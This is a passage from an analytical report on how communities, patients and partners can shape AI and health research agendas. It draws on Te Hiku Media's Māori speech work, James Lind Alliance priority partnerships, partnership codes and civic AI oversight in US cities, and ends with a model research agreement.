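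Te Hiku has relied more on its own government. Māori have claimed rights in the radio spectrum under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, and Mahelona (2022) says in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a claim over 4G frequencies funded the station's speech research. This put Te Hiku in an unusually strong position, because the money came from a legal claim and the station did not have to impress a donor. A state fund for Māori technology then supported the first recogniser. Scoop reported that in 2019 the government awarded NZ$13 million to Papa Reo, the station's platform for helping small language communities build their own tools. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* calls it a seven-year project and the only one in its programme not led by a university.

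The station's seven-year funding began in 2019 and ends in 2026, so it needs new money. It has a government grant to explore language tools for climate research, according to MBIE, the ministry responsible for science funding. Te Māngai Pāho, the Māori broadcasting funder, has also offered it up to NZ$850,000 for regional news. But Te Māngai Pāho lost NZ$16 million of temporary funding for 2026/27, and a new government contribution replaced only part of it. Ministers could end the research by not renewing such grants, without objecting to any of its questions.

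Te Hiku can at least run its speech recogniser on modest equipment. The model has about 120 million parameters, the numbers set during training, compared with 1,550 million in the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper. Te Hiku trained its early models on a computer it bought at half price. Building a large language model in te reo would be much harder. A University of Waikato report on the possibility discusses methods that save money by training only a small number of extra parameters, but these require starting from a model that somebody else has built and could stop offering. Even smaller projects have trouble getting computing power. When a university team made a synthetic Māori voice, a Wellington company donated the computing power to run it, but only for a year.

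### When companies take the data anyway

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser for many languages, in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo. That is more than four times as much te reo as Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign. OpenAI did not have to persuade speakers to take part, as Te Hiku had done with groups such as canoe-racing teams.

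Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data and who had given it the right to build on that data and release the result. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without te reo Māori unless it had permission to use the language. The reply began by noting that the request was on the page for the English-only version.

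The licence covers only Te Hiku's archive, so a company that is refused those recordings can find others in public videos, whose makers never thought about AI. This weakens the bargaining position the station hoped to keep, and increasingly so as models need less data per language. The station still has the quality of its archive, since the web has few recordings of people born before 1930, and its knowledge of what good te reo sounds like.

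Te Hiku also still has a say in what counts as success for its own community, but a learner using a free Whisper app may not know that anyone disputes the app's pronunciation. Māori experts were still asking for stronger protections in June 2026, according to *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026).

The harm from scraping is less obvious for Masakhane, which wanted people to use its data. The risk is that a large company uses the network's datasets to offer translation in Yoruba, and funders then decide that Yoruba no longer needs its own researchers.

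### When the community disagrees

Referring to "the community" can also hide disagreement among its members. The companies that wanted Māori recordings found Māori speakers to work with, and those speakers may have thought an app justified working with them. In *Who Owns the Future?*, a radio report by Tukaki (2026), the technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker urges Māori to help shape AI and not only consume it, which could mean building separately or joining the companies.

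The Māori writer Taiuru thinks discussions of data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership in favour of Eurocentric ones. He has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's original licence. His complaint is serious for the station because the station bases its authority on Māori custom.

Even the measure of success favours some speakers. Te Hiku admits that its benchmark leans towards the far-northern dialect and that most of the bilingual voices are men's. When the recogniser improved for the oldest native speakers, it became slightly worse for younger ones and for people who switch between te reo and English. The station accepted this because it aimed to restore the elders' sound. A teenager who learned te reo at school might have chosen differently, and she is more likely to use the software than someone born in 1928. Most of the five tribes' members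 (84%) also live outside the region.

One response is to keep decisions close to the people whose voices are involved. The university team with the synthetic voice is discussing guardianship with the three tribes of the woman who supplied it, and does not plan to release the model publicly. This avoids asking one organisation to speak for all Māori, but it requires a separate negotiation for every voice.

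Masakhane's volunteers also had to deal with dialects when they worked on Igbo. The training text mixed several, and the person correcting the translations had to pick one. Because the data and models are public, a speaker of another dialect who disagrees with that choice can make her own version. By contrast, a Māori speaker from the south who disagrees with Te Hiku has to persuade the station or start recording her own elders.

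## Agreements, codes and methods for sharing control

Te Hiku and Masakhane could choose their own questions because they ran their own projects. Most patients, charities and sociologists join projects that somebody else runs. Their say over the questions depends on what the other partners have promised and whether anyone can enforce those promises. Funders, academies and researchers have drawn up many such promises, but few have been in use long enough to judge.

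### How patients and clinicians rank research questions

The most developed method covers funding and the choice of problem. The James Lind Alliance, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) funds, helps to run priority setting partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about an illness or a kind of care. The partnerships respond to a mismatch between the research that patients and health professionals want and the research that scientists do, which Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. The Alliance has helped to run more than 200 partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

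The James Lind Alliance's *How does a JLA PSP work?* lists seven steps, from forming a steering group to publishing a top ten. *Identifying research priorities for digital technology in mental healthcare*, by Hollis, Sampson and colleagues, describes a partnership that ran from 2016 to 2018.

Its steering group excluded developers of mental health technology and anyone with a commercial interest. Charity staff and researchers who were not clinicians could join the discussion, but decisions required a quorum of two people with experience of mental health problems or of caring, and two health or social care practitioners. People with technical knowledge could therefore comment but not decide, which was the position of patients or field staff in most of the earlier AI projects, where the AI team decided.

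The partnership then reduced a very long list to a short one:

| Stage | People | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect questions by survey, in workshops and in an online chat, and add some from treatment guidelines | 644 | 1,529 |
| Remove vague questions and those outside the agreed scope | Researchers, with a subgroup of the steering group | 1,369 |
| Merge similar questions, then remove those that research cannot answer or already has | The same | 134 |
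| Ask people to pick their ten most important from a random 45 | 628 | 26 |
| Discuss and rank them at a one-day workshop | 27 | 10 |

At the workshop, three mixed groups ranked the 26 questions, printed on cards, by importance. The organisers combined the three rankings, reshuffled the groups and had them revise the result. All the participants then settled the final order together, with a show of hands where they could not agree.

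A company that sells a therapy app has little reason to ask the winning question, which was about the benefits and risks of delivering care through technology instead of face to face, and the effects of losing human contact.

Only five of the final ten priorities had been in the top ten of the second survey. Discussion let 27 people replace half of what 628 had chosen, though it may well have improved the list. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* that uncertainty about how to run the process can affect which priorities it produces.

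The first survey also asked what people wanted to know about using digital technology for mental health problems. Someone who mainly wanted a shorter wait for a therapist had to phrase that as a question about technology or leave it out.

### Funders don't have to follow the list

No one is required to fund research on a top ten priority. NIHR has a standing call for studies that address these priorities, which is probably the strongest support they get. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* counted 515 priorities from 51 partnerships over five years, so the priorities also compete with one another for funding.

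Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. They knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received funding. Funders told them that a partnership's top ten priorities were one of many influences on their decisions, along with their own remit, government policy and the views of review panels. The partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose causes and treatment doctors dispute, could not persuade any clinical researchers to join its steering group, and seven years later nobody in the UK had studied its priorities.

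In 2015 a research network for children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland asked its clinician members, but no patients, for research priorities. Multi-centre studies have since addressed most of them. Those members could start the studies themselves, but patients who rank questions still need researchers who want to answer them. A partnership that ends when it publishes its list cannot keep asking researchers to take up its questions.

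A partnership on congenital heart disease tried to solve this by setting up a research network afterwards. Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025) give an unusually frank account of it in *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*. Their account is also relevant to the three usual objections to shared control.

The first is cost. A partnership costs £60,000 to £80,000 on average, and NIHR doesn't fund individual partnerships. A fashion entrepreneur paid for this one because a relative had the condition. Its main costs came to about £60,500, of which £4,500 went to patients and parents for their time. Smaller versions are possible. For *Research priorities for intensive care*, 55 people in Queensland submitted questions and 16 met to agree on twelve priorities, though such a small group can hardly represent the whole state.

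The second objection is delay. Two and a half years passed between the first proposal and the published list, and an AI team that waited that long would find its software out of date. The research question might stay relevant for longer, though. For example, it is still worth asking, as it was in 2018, whether therapy works as well by phone as in person.

The third objection, about who represents whom, is harder to answer. Severe heart defects are about twice as common among South Asian and Black children in the UK as among white children. The organisers translated their survey into several languages, put up posters in mosques and appeared on a Muslim television channel. Of 387 responses from patients and families, 17 came from people of Asian heritage and two from Black people, and nobody filled in a translated form. Talking to families at clinic appointments was the only approach that seemed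 to help.

The survey also limited what the parents who did answer could ask. It told people not to ask about the causes of heart defects, because the steering group wanted questions that could lead to clinical trials within ten years. People, mostly parents, submitted 129 questions about causes anyway. Drury and colleagues counted these questions, admitted that the topic clearly mattered to families and promised a separate paper on it, but none of the questions could enter the top ten.

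### Four summaries of the same discussion

Whoever summarises people's concerns can influence which ones reach the final list, and an event in North Carolina in September 2025 gave a rare chance to see how much. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, and Elon University invited about 450 people to discuss which questions researchers should ask about the role of humans as AI develops. The 178 who came in person could join one of 23 groups, most of them on education and work, health, creativity or government. The organisers then gave four teams of participants the same file, which contained all the groups' notes.

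One team used RTI's own AI tools and presented a first summary within an hour, while a member read every note without AI. Another had GPT-5 score each question from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as clarity and feasibility, and counted how often similar ideas came up. The third discussed the notes with ChatGPT on a video call and turned them into testable claims. Each member of the fourth team took one topic and chose a method, using Claude, Copilot or a short program.

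On health, the first team asked how to make AI tools trustworthy and fair to people whom health services neglect. The third asked whether AI scheduling tools change how many patients complete a referral. The fourth asked how to protect doctors' independence and patients' health when these conflict with efficiency and profit. A funder would send these questions to quite different researchers, although all three came from the same conversations.

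The teams differed in members, instructions and software at once, so we can't tell from the event how much of the variation came from AI. The scoring method is predictably biased towards questions that researchers already know how to answer, because it rewards feasibility. In the mental health partnership, a subgroup with its own quorum of patients and practitioners had to approve each stage of the sorting, which was a partial safeguard against this bias.

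### Codes for unequal partners

Several codes cover a research partnership from start to finish. An EU-funded project published the TRUST Code in 2018 to stop "ethics dumping", in which researchers from rich countries carry out research in poorer ones that an ethics committee at home would forbid. Its 23 articles are based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. The first requires researchers to work out with local partners whether a study is relevant locally. Others cover local researchers' role in study design, data ownership and authorship, and fair pay for helpers such as interpreters.

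The Swiss commission for research partnerships with developing countries (KFPE) has eleven principles, the first of which is to set the agenda together. Others include clarifying responsibilities, sharing data and networks, and pooling profits and merits. The principles are accompanied by seven questions, starting with why the partners want to work together.

The Cape Town Statement grew out of a 2022 world conference on research integrity and contains 20 recommendations on fairness and equity. Its main contribution is to classify unfair partnership as a failure of research integrity. If universities applied it, they would have to investigate a professor who collects data in Malawi and leaves her Malawian colleagues off the paper, as they already investigate researchers who invent data.

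Funders can enforce all three by refusing grants, and the European Commission has adopted the TRUST Code as a reference for its research programmes. A local partner who discovers halfway through a project that the agenda is already fixed has much less recourse, because such codes are seldom contracts. There is also little evidence on whether the codes change who chooses the research question.

Under the KFPE's first principle, the social scientist who joined the crop-improvement programme late would have had good reason to complain. The principle would not have lengthened the grant, because USAID set its length, and a code that only researchers sign doesn't bind the funder.

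### Guidelines for work between disciplines

These codes mostly address differences between countries. In *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines*, Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2023), who are mainly at Swedish universities, propose guidelines for differences between disciplines. They want reviewers of AI research to ask routinely, "justify why only one discipline was applied?" Unlike a team of computer scientists, a mixed team currently has to explain itself to reviewers from each field.

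*On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* (Dignum, Casey and colleagues, 2024, revised version) argues for the agonistic-antagonistic mode, in which disciplines challenge one another's assumptions. In studies of AI's "ethical, legal and social issues", engineers usually build the technology and social scientists comment afterwards. The paper's seven principles include giving interdisciplinary research more time, judging it more by how it engages the public than by citations, and looking beyond technical fixes. For example, researchers may use AI to manage traffic lights so that cars flow better without asking how to have fewer cars.

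Journals and funders could adopt the reviewers' question immediately. Some of the answers would probably be good, since plenty of work on faster algorithms needs only one discipline, but some papers would probably list sociologists who had barely influenced them. Dignum and colleagues offer the principles as a starting point for discussion and report no trial of them. The 2023 version also called for evaluation that recognises power relations in collaborations. Yet no principle in either version covers who holds the budget or the data, or who can say no, so a team could follow all seven and still run in the subordination-service mode.

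### Public computing power

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation and other federal agencies launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which lets researchers in the United States apply for time on public supercomputers and for services that companies donate. Applicants propose their own projects, so a linguist can get compute without taking on a company's question. The agencies set the terms and can enforce them by refusing or ending an allocation.

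Donors can still tie their services to particular research topics. At the launch, OpenAI offered credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social impact, and Anthropic offered access to researchers working on climate change. A scheme that relies on such gifts will find it easier to provide resources for some questions than for others.

Public compute also has limits. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training the largest general-purpose models at more than a billion dollars, which no community process can realistically match. The paper therefore focuses on systems that people adapt from those models.

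The list of projects that NAIRR supports shows what researchers did with the compute, but not which questions they would have dropped without it. Comparing these researchers with applicants who narrowly missed out would be more informative.

### Agreeing on what counts as success

In medicine, researchers sometimes agree on a core outcome set, a minimum list of results that every study of a subject should report. *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes a project to produce one for AI that helps people read scans and other medical images. Such a tool can improve care, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clinicians respond. For example, a program that finds more tumours doesn't help patients if radiologists ignore it. Once a list exists, journals and regulators can ask why a study left something out, which makes it harder for an AI team to report only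 accuracy. Whether this gives patients any power depends on who draws up the list.

A project in Montréal went further and let residents define what counts as an inclusive public space. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on images of public spaces. The organisations supplied 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive, which the project condensed into six criteria. Participants then compared pairs of images 37,710 times, and Mushkani used these choices to adjust an image generator.

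At a workshop, residents made 2,100 further judgements. They preferred the adjusted model in 700, the original in 300 and neither in 1,100. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a finding, a sign that people hadn't settled what they wanted. A developer could leave them out and report a 70% success rate. In related studies of Montréal streets, a single score would have hidden how much residents disagreed. Discussion brought them closer together on some criteria but never removed the disagreement, and they agreed less about inclusivity than about things they could see in a photograph.

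### Statements of who did what

Many journals now ask authors to state who did what, often using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. One role, "conceptualization", includes forming a study's overall goals, so these contribution statements can show when everyone who set the research question came from one partner.

Journals can refuse a paper that lacks a contribution statement, but they can't easily check whether the statement is true. A lead author can credit a patient with conceptualization just for attending one meeting. The list of roles also has no separate role for winning a community's trust or for explaining technical results so that patients can discuss them. Coordinators did this work in the British health consortia.

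Some projects have used authorship to share control. The congenital heart partnership made every patient and parent on its steering group a co-author. *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024), a paper about standards for tackling bias in health AI, lists public and patient members as its first four authors. Authorship gives people proper recognition for their work. It comes too late to change the research question, although a partner who expects to be an author has more reason to argue about what that question should be.

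### When consultation changes nothing

The main criticism of all these measures is that people can take part at every stage and still change nothing. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise several reviews of participation in AI, which found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing decisions with them, and that most invite people only after designers have settled the main features. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing". Consultation can then be worse than none, because the organisation can truthfully say it listened, which makes it harder for opponents to object.

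Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why this keeps happening even where officials mean well. They draw on James Scott, the scholar of hidden resistance, who also wrote about how states simplify what they govern. Their argument has three steps:

1. A public body can account only for what it has recorded.
2. It fixes the categories for recording people's views before it meets them, in tender documents, report templates and the like.
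3. The objections that would restrict it most, such as "don't use this at all", fit none of the categories.

They call this the legibility trap. More detailed records don't help, because they use the same categories.

Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three American cases. In one, a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has since 2016 scored families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings. Its evaluation listed staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among those it had consulted, but no families whom the program scores. An ethics review focused on accuracy and did not address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of risk. Affected families objected to treating them that way in a separate study, which one of the program's developers co-wrote, so people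 close to the project knew of the objection.

Detroit police bought facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Residents organised against it for years. At a hearing in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told councillors that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. One councillor explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, he treated a charge of racism as one preference to weigh against another.

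The Detroit evidence is thin on this point because it comes from a local radio station's report, which can't include everything the councillors said. They may have understood Petty and disagreed. A councillor who sides with Detroit's crime victims hasn't necessarily ignored anyone. The families in Allegheny were in a different position, closer to never getting a vote than to losing one.

Pandey and Saxena's argument rests on three cases from one country, which can't establish a general law. They say a well-designed consultation would refute their argument if it gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority, but they found none in the literature they reviewed. The argument also fits the heart partnership, where the organisers had ruled out the causes of heart defects as a topic before any parent answered, although, unlike in the three cases, they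 kept count of what they had turned away.

### Vetoes, pay and audits

One reply is to give people the right to refuse. Pandey and Saxena's third case is Oakland, California, where a law requires the city council to approve any surveillance technology before the police acquire it. The council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. They attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

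- The power to refuse existed in law before any particular proposal.
- The body reviewing the technology was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, and residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to report on it every year.

The elected council holds the veto, and the commission only advises. That may be better than it sounds, since voters can remove a councillor. Early Scandinavian participatory design projects also had outside backing, from trade unions that could bargain with employers regardless of what happened in the design workshop.

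Exceptions can undo a veto. Detroit passed its own law in 2021, requiring a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology. But the law let the police act without approval in "exigent circumstances" and left them to define the term. A city needs some provision for emergencies, but it can have one without letting the police decide how long an emergency lasts.

The second reply is pay, and Oakland shows why it matters. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had not handed over documents it had requested. People with jobs and children can't chase a police department for paperwork every week. But people who depend on an agency's fees may hesitate to annoy it, as some non-profits hesitated to criticise their university partners. Payment is safer if it comes from a third party and continues even when the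 people being paid say no to the agency.

The third reply, auditing, is the weakest on its own. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, point out that disclosure has no effect if people can't understand it or act on it. A city might publish 400 pages on how an algorithm issues parking fines without helping a driver who was fined unfairly. An audit becomes useful when a bad result has consequences. Mushkani proposes that cities write this into their contracts with suppliers, including a right to inspect the system, an expiry date for permission to use it, and a way for residents to challenge its results.

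### A one-page agreement

These pieces fit together in a small project. Suppose a hospital treats 120 people with kidney failure, who come in three times a week for a machine to clean their blood. The machines record blood pressure throughout, and an AI team wants to predict sudden drops. The hospital wants fewer emergencies. The patients' group says its members are too exhausted after treatment to cook or work. A funder offers £300,000 for two years, and the three partners sign this:

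1. **Funding.** The funder pays £30,000 of the grant directly to the patients' group, for members' time and a part-time coordinator. The group keeps it if the project stops. Every partner learns who is paying before signing.
2. **Problem.** Nobody builds anything for three months. A committee of two patients, two clinicians and two AI researchers then chooses the question and the order of the work. No decision counts unless both patients and both clinicians take part. The hospital and the patients' group may each reject any question. The AI team may rule one out only by stating in writing what data, method or money is missing.
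3. **Data and compute.** The AI team may use the records for the chosen question only. Any other use needs fresh consent from the hospital and the patients' group. The team sets aside ten working days, and the compute, for analyses that the patients' group requests.
4. **Success.** The committee picks the main measure before building starts. The hospital stops using the system after a year unless it shows the committee that this measure has improved. In an emergency the hospital may change the system without asking, but the change lapses after 14 days.
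5. **Publication and credit.** Any partner may publish. The others get 30 days to point out errors and personal information, but they can't block the paper. It states who proposed the question, which questions the committee rejected and why, and any partner's dissent. Everyone who helped choose the question gets the chance to earn authorship.
6. **Enforcement.** The funder holds back £45,000 until a reviewer whom all three partners have accepted confirms that they kept to the agreement.

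The first clause follows Epoch's later rule on naming funders. The second uses the mental health partnership's quorum, makes the patients' group a co-leader, and covers the order of the work, which is one of Wagner's tests of independence. The third applies the CARE principle of community authority over data. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the hospital, as in Oakland, and closes the gap in Detroit's law.

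At the first committee meeting, the patients ask for research on exhaustion. The AI team replies that the records contain no data on it. The second clause requires the team to say what data is missing, which is a rating from 1 to 10 that patients could text the next morning. Eight weeks of ratings would cost £9,000. The committee agrees on a new research question, which is what machine settings go with less exhaustion the next day. The AI team still has an interesting technical problem, and blood pressure will probably be part of the answer, but the measure of success is now the patients' rating.

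The AI team could refuse to sign the agreement and find a hospital that asks for less, so the patients' veto works only while the other parties want this project. If the two patients on the committee are both retired, they may overlook patients who come in the evening after work and would rather have shorter sessions than feel better the next day. The coordinator can ask patients on every shift, but someone will still have to choose between their preferences.

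When three partners can each say no, they may not agree on anything. The funder would then have spent £30,000 and three months' salaries to learn that the hospital, the researchers and the patients wanted different things. Without the agreement, the funder might have learned this only after two years, when the project had produced a system that predicted blood pressure very well but that nobody on the ward had asked for.
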